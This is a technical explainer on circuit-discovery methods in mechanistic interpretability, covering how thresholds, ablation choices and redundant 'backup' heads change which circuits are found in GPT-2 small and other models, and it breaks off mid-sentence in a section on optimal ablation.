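# Circuit discovery in language models: sensitivity to settings and computational cost

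## What does a circuit-discovery method do?

Circuit discovery is a group of techniques in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher starts with a trained language model and one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searches for the small part of the model that produces it. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's internal connections that the researcher claims produces the behaviour. Researchers have most often studied GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, because its size makes it practical to run many experiments.

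### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like the models behind current AI assistants. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that rises with the predicted probability that the token comes next. To compute the logits, the model keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Each of the 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

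None of these components replaces the vector it receives. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, each head and each MLP computes an output of its own and adds it to a shared running sum, the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the vector at any depth is simply

residual stream = token's starting vector + outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs

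When an MLP in layer 10 takes this sum as its input, the output of a head in layer 2 is still one of the terms. A researcher can therefore ask how the MLP's output would change if that one term were different.

The computational graph represents the model in a way that makes such questions precise. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, plus the starting vectors and the final output, and an edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so every node has an edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The number of edges is so large partly because each head has separate query, key and value inputs, each with its own incoming edges. Researchers can also draw a finer graph with single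 neurons as nodes, or a coarser one with whole layers.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Hanna and colleagues define it as the minimal one that behaves like the whole model on the task. In practice, researchers usually make a weaker claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether a collection of components is enough for the behaviour, without showing that it is the smallest such collection. The test also doesn't rule out that a different collection would pass.

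### Two standard tasks

To look for the circuit behind a behaviour, a researcher needs prompts that reliably elicit the behaviour and a number, called a metric, that measures it. The same two tasks appear throughout the literature.

| | Indirect object identification (IOI) | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" |
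| Right answer | Mary | any number from 33 to 99 |
| Corrupted prompt | the second "John" becomes "Sally" | "1732" becomes "1701" |
| Metric | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" (the logit difference) | total probability of 33 to 99 minus total probability of 00 to 32 |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A model can solve it by finding the names in a sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang's team traced this behaviour by hand to a circuit of 26 attention heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task, on which the model reaches a probability difference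 of 0.817, where 1 would be perfect.

The corrupted prompt keeps the clean prompt's grammar and subject matter but removes what the behaviour depends on. When Sally hands over the drink, neither Mary nor John appears twice, and the model assigns the two names about equal probability. When the start year is 1701 instead of 1732, the model shifts probability to end years that would be wrong for 1732. Wang's team used another way to corrupt the sentence about the drink, replacing all the names with three unrelated ones.

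### Patching one edge

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves every node's output, then runs it on the clean prompt while replacing one internal value with the saved one. The model computes everything downstream of the replacement as usual, and the metric shows how much the change mattered.

Take an IOI prompt with a clean logit difference of 3.0 (the numbers here are invented), and an edge from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 9. In the sum that enters the later head, the researcher swaps the earlier head's clean output for its corrupted output. Every other node still receives the clean version. If the logit difference now falls to 2.4, the edge score is

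3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6

If the researcher had patched the whole node instead of the edge, the corrupted output would have entered every later component, and the score would have combined the effects of many routes through the model. Scores can also be negative. If patching another edge raises the logit difference to 3.2, that edge scores −0.2, which means it was reducing the model's preference for the right answer. Wang's team found heads with this effect in IOI and named them Negative Name Mover Heads. Some authors subtract in the other order, which reverses the signs.

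Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing an internal value to remove its information. The simplest ablation sets the value to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results and suggested that later components may rely on the average value of an earlier one, so setting it to zero also disrupts them. Their circuit tests instead used an average over many prompts, and other researchers have used random noise.

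Patching in values from a carefully chosen prompt also lets researchers choose which kind of component to locate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language of the text. Because a score reflects only the difference between the two prompts, a component that behaves identically on both scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

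### Testing the whole circuit

An edge score describes one change to an otherwise intact model. It leaves open whether a given set of edges could carry the behaviour alone, and the test for that is faithfulness. The researcher leaves the circuit's edges untouched, ablates all the others at once, and computes

faithfulness = (metric with only the circuit intact − fully corrupted metric) / (full-model metric − fully corrupted metric)

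Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit alone has 2.7, and the fully corrupted model has 0. Faithfulness is then 2.7 / 3.0, or 90%. If the corrupted model had a difference of 1.0 instead, subtracting that baseline from both numbers would give the same circuit a score of 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%. Not all published percentages subtract the corrupted baseline. The 87% that Wang's team report for their IOI circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's 3.56.

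Faithfulness can also exceed 100%. A circuit that leaves out the edges that work against the right answer may score 3.3 where the full model scores 3.0. Such a circuit does better on the task than the model does, so it describes the model less accurately. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore reports two measures, one for how well circuits perform and one for how closely they match the model.

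Single-edge scores do not reliably predict the outcome of this test, because other components can compensate when one is disabled. When Wang's team disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which had been nearly inactive, copied the name instead.

### Score, average, select

Most discovery methods follow the same outline, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) sets out explicitly. The method scores every component on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, averages each component's scores over the dataset, and applies a selection rule to the averages to produce a circuit. Changing the type of average or the selection rule can change the circuit even when the model stays the same. For example, if an edge scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 on three prompt pairs,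 its mean is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 includes it and a threshold of 0.45 excludes it. Using the median, 0.5, would include it at either threshold.

Hyperparameters, the settings that the researcher chooses beforehand, enter at every point of this outline. The level of detail of the graph comes before any scoring, since it fixes what there is to score. The score itself depends on:

- the corrupted prompt and the ablation value;
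- the metric;
- the direction of patching, because one can also insert clean values into a corrupted run;
- whether the method measures each effect or estimates it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. When averaging over prompts, researchers choose which prompts to use, how many, and whether to take the mean or the median. When selecting edges, they set either a minimum effect or a fixed number of top-ranked edges, and decide whether strongly negative edges count. The rule for assembling the circuit also matters. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search through the graph than from taking the edges with the largest scores.

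The methods fall into three families, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes in detail. Exact patching measures each component's effect directly. This requires a separate run of the model for every component, so it takes a lot of compute, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Gradient approximation estimates all the effects at once from the derivatives of the metric. Mask learning trains a number for each component that sets how much of it to keep, with a penalty that pushes as many of these numbers as possible towards zero.

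Two kinds of method fit the outline only loosely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an automated search that deletes edges as it goes, so each measurement depends on earlier deletions. Mask learning adjusts all the components together and has no separate scoring step. Both still need a dataset, an ablation value, a metric and a setting that controls the circuit's size.

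### Why a changing circuit is a problem

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits that share no edges to 1 for identical circuits. When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of edges they share. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have 120 distinct edges between them, so their index is 80 / 120, or 0.67. If they share 50, the index is 0.33.

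How much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the circuit is for. One purpose is explanation, and a good explanation should allow predictions. Wang's team tested this with IOI. Their circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on these passages, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The team concedes that someone could have found such passages without the circuit. Another purpose is auditing, and Elhage and colleagues hoped reverse engineering would help explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. A third purpose is editing, because correcting a fact or removing a behaviour by changing a model's internals requires knowing which components to change.

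All of these uses treat the circuit as a fact about the model. If the circuit changes when the researcher replaces a mean with a median, the explanation partly describes the researcher's procedure. An auditor might find a suspicious component in the circuit at one threshold and miss it at another, and an edit might target components that looked important under only one configuration. Méloux and colleagues warn that such unstable results can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

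Some changes in a circuit are legitimate. Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to things that should not affect the finding, such as random seeds, small adjustments of the settings and paraphrases of the prompt. The corrupted prompt does not obviously belong on that list because, as Mueller and colleagues argue, it largely defines the task. If the corruption replaces one name with a random one, the task is to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. Different circuits from two corruptions may therefore both be correct, because they may explain different tasks, while different circuits from two random seeds are inconsistent results for the same task.

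## Why does the threshold decide which circuit is found?

Nearly every discovery method ends by applying a threshold. Edges on one side of the threshold form the circuit, and the method discards the rest, however close to the threshold they are. ACDC, an automated search that deletes edges as it goes, depends on its threshold more than most methods do because it applies the threshold after every measurement.

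### How ACDC works

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to automate what researchers had been doing by hand, which was to patch one connection after another and discard those that made no difference. It measures the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a comparison of two probability distributions over the next token:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the full model gives a token, and q is the probability that the reduced model gives it. The divergence is 0 when the two models agree on every token, and it grows as they move apart. Given pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold, tau, the search runs as follows:

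1. Take the full graph as the current subgraph.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge that enters the node, replace its value with the corrupted one, leave all earlier deletions in place, and compute the average KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than tau, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. When no edges remain to test, return the subgraph.

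Suppose tau is 0.05 and three edges enter the output node (the numbers are invented). Patching the first edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.02, so ACDC deletes it. Patching the second edge as well adds 0.04, bringing the divergence to 0.06, so ACDC deletes that edge too. Patching the third would add 0.07, bringing the divergence to 0.13, so ACDC keeps it. The subgraph now differs from the full model by 0.06, which is more than tau, although each deletion added less than tau. With tau at 0.03, ACDC would have kept the second edge and tested the third against a different subgraph. Changing the threshold therefore changes the later measurements as well as the decisions based on them.

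In its headline 2023 result, on the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small with the threshold tau at 0.01585. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-found circuit but made up at most about a quarter of it, since Conmy's team counted 262 edges when they wrote it out in full. The run measured damage by the task's own probability difference. When the team tried the whole range of thresholds, this metric recovered the known circuit less well than KL divergence did.

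### The same search at other settings

The paper's appendices show how much the discovered circuit changes with tau and the metric. They include a third task, Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer completes a Python function's documentation with the right variable name.

| Task | Damage measured by | tau | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.01585 | 68 of about 32,000 |
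| IOI | KL divergence | 0.00398 | 443 of 32,923 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 of 1,377 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 of 1,377 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.067 | 98 of 1,377 |

The two Docstring circuits found with KL divergence also behave differently. The full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right variable name. The 258-edge circuit has 0.58, but the 34-edge circuit has −1.7, so on average it favours a wrong name. Even so, the 34-edge circuit closely resembles the 37-edge circuit that other researchers had described by hand, which has −1.6. Small losses also added up, as in the invented example, and the 34-edge circuit ended with a divergence of 1.2 from the full model, more than twelve times the tau used for each deletion.

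On IOI, the threshold decided whether ACDC found an entire class of components, the Negative Name Mover Heads, which work against the right answer. With tau at 0.0575, all nine heads in the result belonged to the hand-found circuit, but the negative heads were missing. Lowering tau to 0.00398 recovered them, along with a number of heads that nobody had documented as part of the circuit. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the first run used a coarser graph that did not separate the query, key and value inputs.) With logit difference as the measure of damage, the negative heads did not appear at any threshold. ACDC deletes an edge if the measured damage is below tau, and removing a harmful edge improves the logit difference, so the damage is negative and falls below every positive tau. KL divergence does rise when such an edge is removed, because the output moves away from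 the full model's, but the rise is small, so the edge survives only if tau is low.

The choice of ablation could matter even more than tau. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched with corrupted values but recovered the exact circuit at any positive tau when it patched with zeros. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the algorithms they tested are "very sensitive to hyperparameter and metric choice".

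### Why no value of tau is natural

Tau is measured in units of the metric, so a tau of 0.05 can refer to a divergence, a logit difference or a difference in probability. The same tau can also be a very different fraction of the full effect on different tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 small's metric changes from clean to corrupted prompts. The logit difference falls by 12.84 when the prompt asks for a country, as in "Tirana, the capital of", and by 3.77 on IOI. On subject–verb agreement, the metric is a difference in probabilities and falls by 0.32. A tau of 0.1 is therefore less than 1% of the full effect on the first task, about 3% on the second and almost a third on the last.

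Dividing tau by the full effect would remove the units, but the researcher would still have to decide what share of the effect is negligible. A sensible share also depends on how finely the researcher divides the graph. If a head influences a later head through separate query, key and value edges, each edge may carry only a third of that influence. A threshold that keeps the single edge between the two heads in a coarser graph can then remove all three edges.

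Performance offers little help in choosing a threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment with ACDC that fixed one tau per model, based on circuit size and faithfulness. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three, but changed transfer efficiency, one of the study's measures of circuit performance, by at most 5.5 percentage points. The paper presents this as evidence that its conclusions are robust to the threshold, which is reasonable for conclusions about performance. But if a circuit can double in size and perform almost the same, performance can't show whether the additional edges belong to it.

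### Fixed effect or fixed size

The common alternative to setting a minimum effect is to fix the number of edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) sorts all edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. This solves the problem of units, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. It also makes circuits easier to compare, since they start out equal in size.

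The drawback of fixing the number of edges, k, is that k doesn't indicate how strong the selected edges are. A top-100 rule returns 100 edges even if only 20 matter, or if the model can't do the task and every score is noise. A minimum-effect threshold would return 20 edges in the first case and perhaps none in the second. A good k for one task also doesn't carry over to the next. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges on each of their tasks, and went up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful.

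The final circuit can also have fewer than k edges, because some of the selected edges may connect to dead ends. A node with no outgoing edge in the circuit can't pass its output to anything else in it. A node with no incoming edge receives only corrupted input, so it behaves as though it were outside the circuit. Hanna's team therefore deletes such nodes and their edges, and repeats this until no dead ends remain. Suppose the top 100 edges include one from head A to head B but none out of B. The procedure deletes the edge from A to B, and if A has no other outgoing edge, it also deletes every edge into A. If an edge from B to the output had ranked 100th instead of 101st, the whole chain would have stayed, so one borderline score can determine whether the circuit keeps many edges with much higher scores.

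Hanna's greedy search avoids part of this problem. It starts from the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, so every edge it adds has a route to the output. But it can't add a strong edge far from the output until it has added the weaker edges that connect it.

A better search for the highest-scoring set of edges does not help much. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the highest possible total score under fixed constraints, in this case a budget of k edges and a circuit without dead ends. In early experiments, the new method achieved clearly higher total scores than greedy search, but the circuits were not much more faithful. The team suspects that the scores are too far from the edges' true importance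 for a better selection to help much.

### How a cut amplifies noise

Edge scores also depend on which prompts are in the dataset. A threshold can turn small differences in these scores into large changes in the circuit, as the example with six hypothetical edges shows.

| Edge | Score on first dataset | Score on second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.099 |
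| D | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| E | 0.098 | 0.104 |
| F | 0.095 | 0.102 |

A threshold of 0.10 gives the circuit A, B, C, D on the first dataset and A, B, E, F on the second. No edge's score differs by more than 0.011 between the datasets, but the circuits share only two of six edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.33. Keeping the top four edges produces the same two circuits, so fixing the circuit's size does not reduce the difference here. A threshold of 0.30 would give A and B on both datasets, and a Jaccard index of 1.

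How much the circuit changes depends on how many edges have scores near the threshold, relative to how much the scores typically vary. A threshold in a wide gap between scores is safe, but one placed where scores are densely packed will separate edges that can't be distinguished from the data. In ACDC the effect can spread further, because a different decision about an early edge changes the subgraph against which the algorithm tests every later edge.

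One remedy is to keep only edges whose scores are clearly distinguishable from noise. Nikankin and colleagues tried this after finding that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten samples of IOI data. They bootstrapped the dataset (resampled it with replacement) to compute a 95% confidence interval for each edge's average score, and kept an edge only if its whole interval lay beyond a significance threshold. In the example above, a filter of this kind would probably return the stable circuit A and B, but it would drop C, D, E and F even though each has a real effect of about 0.1.

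On validation data, the filter improved the measure of circuit performance for all six combinations of model and task, but it brought circuits closer to the model's own behaviour for only two of them. This is consistent with the trade-off. The filter also has its own threshold, and an edge whose interval just clears it on one dataset can fail on another.

### Redundant components and the order of the search

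Even without noise, the same model, data and threshold can give different circuits. This happens when two components do the same job and either would be enough. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this property. Two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP combines their outputs, x and y, as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The MLP outputs 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0, so it computes a logical OR.

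ACDC tests one head first. Setting that head's output to 0 leaves the result at 1, so the measured damage is zero and the algorithm deletes the edge. When it then tests the second head, the result falls to 0 because the first head can no longer compensate, so the algorithm keeps that edge. Testing the heads in the opposite order would keep the other edge instead. The two possible circuits have no head in common, so their Jaccard index over these two edges is 0. Lowering tau does not help, because the first deletion causes no damage.

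If edges are instead scored separately on the intact model, each head scores zero because the other is still present, so applying the threshold removes both. Conmy's team observed this with a method that ranks heads by gradients. A mask-learning method recovered one of the two heads but also included several nodes that did not belong.

They also found that the order in which ACDC visits heads affected its results in a trained model. By default, ACDC visits later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On a task called induction, in which a two-layer model continues a sequence it has seen before (completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"), they got better results by visiting lower-numbered heads first. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nothing about what the model computes justifies this setting.

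Measuring faithfulness can't show what such a search has missed. Wang and colleagues describe a model that contains two identical circuits and combines their outputs with an OR. Either circuit alone is fully faithful, although the model uses both. They therefore proposed a further test, completeness, which disables the same components in the circuit and in the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. If a researcher proposes only one of the two circuits as the explanation and then disables all of it, that circuit fails but the full model still works because it has the other one.

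The number of possible sets to disable grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so the team could test only some of them. Their IOI circuit passed when they disabled random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the circuit's logit difference was 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference.

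### Backup heads

The IOI circuit contains a real case of near-redundancy. When a researcher disables its three primary heads, the Name Mover Heads, other heads take over. Wang and colleagues chose k = 8, taking the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout, and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these heads behave much like the originals, and the other four treat the two names in various ways.

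Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Its cause is uncertain, but Wang's team suggest dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three primary heads lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

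*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw makes no difference when causes are removed one at a time. The primary heads are in Suzy's position. Scored alone, they have an effect of 0.14, while the backups have an effect of 0.74. A threshold between those values keeps the backups and discards the primary heads, which normally perform the task.

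The solution in the bottle example is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. Vaidyanathan's team does the same in the model by pinning components downstream of the patched ones to their clean values, so that they can't compensate. The primaries then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which restores the expected order. But when the team built pinning into a full discovery method, pinning every eligible component lowered all their evaluation scores on two of three models and improved only one score on the third.

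A completely dormant backup is even harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and individual effect as a component that does nothing, so no threshold on these scores can separate the two. They instead measure each head's effect with the primary heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher has to supply the primary heads in advance, so the method completes a circuit that is already partly known.

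Whether backup heads belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of how the model answers an ordinary IOI prompt can leave out heads that are idle on that prompt, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to include them, because they will otherwise restore it.

### Reporting a curve

Some researchers respond to the threshold problem by reporting results for many thresholds. Conmy and colleagues compared methods over a range of tau, Syed and colleagues reported results for every k, and Hanna and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the number of edges. With results across the range, researchers can't present one lucky setting as typical, and readers can see whether a method's advantage holds at all circuit sizes or only at a few.

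With a ranking, producing the curve takes little compute, because the researcher scores the edges once and cuts the list in many places. The selected sets also nest, so every edge in the top 100 is also in the top 200. ACDC needs a new search for each tau, and its circuits do not always nest. Because the deletions interact, an edge can appear in the circuit for a high tau and be missing from the larger circuit for a lower one.

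A curve describes a family of circuits, so it doesn't give a definite answer to which components produce the behaviour. A researcher who wants to interpret individual heads or edit the model still has to choose one circuit. Hanna's team looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Such a target is easier to understand than a value of tau and can be compared across tasks, but 85% is also a convention, and choosing 90% could add many edges.

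### Soft circuits

The other response is to keep every edge's score and apply no threshold. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this complete list of real-valued scores a soft circuit. Sun compares two soft circuits using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the edges in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

Sun applied this method to addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters and more than 79,000 edges. Each operand had one to eight digits, giving 64 subtasks, and Sun found a separate soft circuit for each. Sun then counted two subtasks as equivalent if their rank correlation reached 0.6. This produced roughly five groups, including one in which the first number was longer and another in which the second was longer. The model's accuracy also differed between these two groups, sometimes by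 more than 20 percentage points when the same two lengths were swapped. A single threshold on every edge might have hidden these graded similarities.

Sun still needed a cut-off, a minimum correlation, to decide whether two subtasks use the same circuit. At a minimum of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, and as the minimum approached 1, each subtask became its own family. Most of the families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79, so the cut-off of 0.6 lies in a range where the number of families was changing quickly. Sun checked the grouping with a two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which does not use the cut-off, and found similar clusters. To show which components the subtasks shared, Sun went back to ordinary circuits made of the top 200 components.

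Rank correlation is also sensitive to noise. For the six invented edges above, the two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, but the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.54 because C, D, E and F change places. Rank correlation gives a swap between two negligible edges the same weight as a swap between two important ones, and a large model has tens of thousands of edges that could change places.

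The greater loss is that a soft circuit can't be tested for faithfulness. It leaves no edges outside the circuit to ablate, so it can't support the claim that a small part of the model is enough for the behaviour. Its scores also measure only the effect of one edge at a time, so a dormant backup gets the same zero score as an edge that does nothing.

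## Which choices besides the threshold change the result?

Before applying a threshold, a researcher decides what to ablate and how. These decisions affect both the edge scores and the test of the finished circuit. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices, listed here with the options Wang's team used to test their IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Wang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads |
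| Component type | nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, noise, or the value from another prompt (resample ablation) | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only specific ones | specific ones |
| Direction | destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | destroy |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it (its complement) | complement |

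Some of the seven earlier studies that Miller's team compared differ only slightly. Conmy's team and the greater-than study both inserted corrupted values at every position outside the circuit, but Conmy's team ablated single edges, while the greater-than study ablated longer paths.

What counts as a good result depends on whether the run is clean or corrupted and whether the intervention targets the circuit or its complement. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating the complement should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring clean values in the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring them only in the complement should not. Restoring clean values in the circuit's nodes is a less strict test than corrupting every edge in the complement, because the restored values can also reach the output through edges outside the circuit. In a clean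 run, corrupting every edge in the complement blocks these routes.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang's team described their IOI circuit as heads joined by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between two of the circuit's heads intact, including connections that the circuit doesn't list. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

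- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from other prompts instead of means lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

The original method gave 87%, but other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name. The scores above 100% are a particular problem for the published circuit because they came from edge ablation at specific positions, the test that best matches what Wang's team claimed.

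Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, possibly because an average over few prompts still contains some information about the names in them. It was also consistently higher when the name that occurs twice came first in the opening clause than when it came second.

The result also depends on whether you average before or after taking percentages. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller's team got substantially higher scores by taking percentages first.

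Neither average describes individual prompts well. The first hides the spread, because prompts on which the circuit does too well cancel those on which it does badly. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name dominate the second average, because dividing by a number near zero can produce a huge percentage. Miller's team found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

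### A model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so when two tests disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. Miller's team therefore used X-Proportion, a transformer compiled from a known program and one of two such models on which Conmy's team had tested ACDC. At each position, X-Proportion outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For example, the input "y, x, z, x, w" produces 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

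The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first MLP and the second head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head, and the head uses it only to learn the position of each token. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. Under zero ablation, the researcher replaces the edge's value with zeros. The head loses the positions and the output changes, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
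2. Under resample ablation, the researcher inserts the value from another input. The third token is still in third place there, so the head receives the same positions and the output does not change. The edge does not belong to the circuit.

Conmy's team defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with methods that patch in values from other inputs or estimate the effect of doing so. Miller's team redefined the correct circuit by resample ablation. They also adapted two of the methods, one based on gradients and one on mask learning, to work on edges instead of nodes. ACDC and the two adapted methods then recovered the circuit perfectly in both X-Proportion and the second compiled model.

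The earlier low scores therefore reflected a mismatch between the search and the answer key, not a failure to search well. (Success on such small models doesn't guarantee success on trained ones, which contain redundant components and many weak effects.)

The example supports a distinction between settings that define the question and nuisance settings. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to compute the proportion from scratch, including the positions, while resample ablation tests what it needs once the positions are given. Miller's team apply the same reasoning to IOI, where zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation over similar sentences holds that mechanism fixed. Nuisance settings, such as the random seed or the order in which ACDC visits edges, shouldn't affect the result because they aren't part of the question.

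### What a replacement inserts

The distinction is less clean in trained models because every replacement removes information and also inserts something.

| Replacement | What the component outputs | What remains of the original information | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | nothing | later components may never have received zeros in training |
| Mean | its average over a set of prompts | whatever those prompts have in common | the average may match no real input |
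| Resample | its value on another prompt | whatever the two prompts share | it also carries the other prompt's details |
| Noise | its value after random noise is added to the input | depends on the amount of noise | the noise can disrupt the mechanism under study |

Resample ablation can push accuracy below chance because the inserted values can point to a wrong answer. In the Sports Players task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. When Miller and colleagues replaced all its activations with means, it chose correctly 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%.

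The type of corruption can also change which attention heads appear important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in IOI prompts, either by adding noise or by replacing the name with a similar one, then restored one head at a time to its clean value. With noise and probability as the metric, they found one of the two heads that detect the repetition but none of the three Name Mover Heads. When they replaced the name instead, they found one Name Mover and neither detector. Noise also made one helpful head appear harmful.

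Their measurements suggest why. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. When the researchers restored the heads that normally guide the Name Movers, the logit difference recovered fully after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively conclude that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. They recommend word replacement whenever a suitable word exists.

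The effect also appeared in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, when it recalled facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Adding noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLPs around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of where the model retrieves facts. Replacing words produced a much weaker peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words produced the sharper peak.

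### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose to calculate the replacement value instead of choosing it. They begin with a question: how well could the model have performed without this component? An ablation can lower performance by deletion, which removes information the model needs, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading or inconsistent information. Only deletion answers the question. Optimal ablation therefore replaces a component's output with the constant

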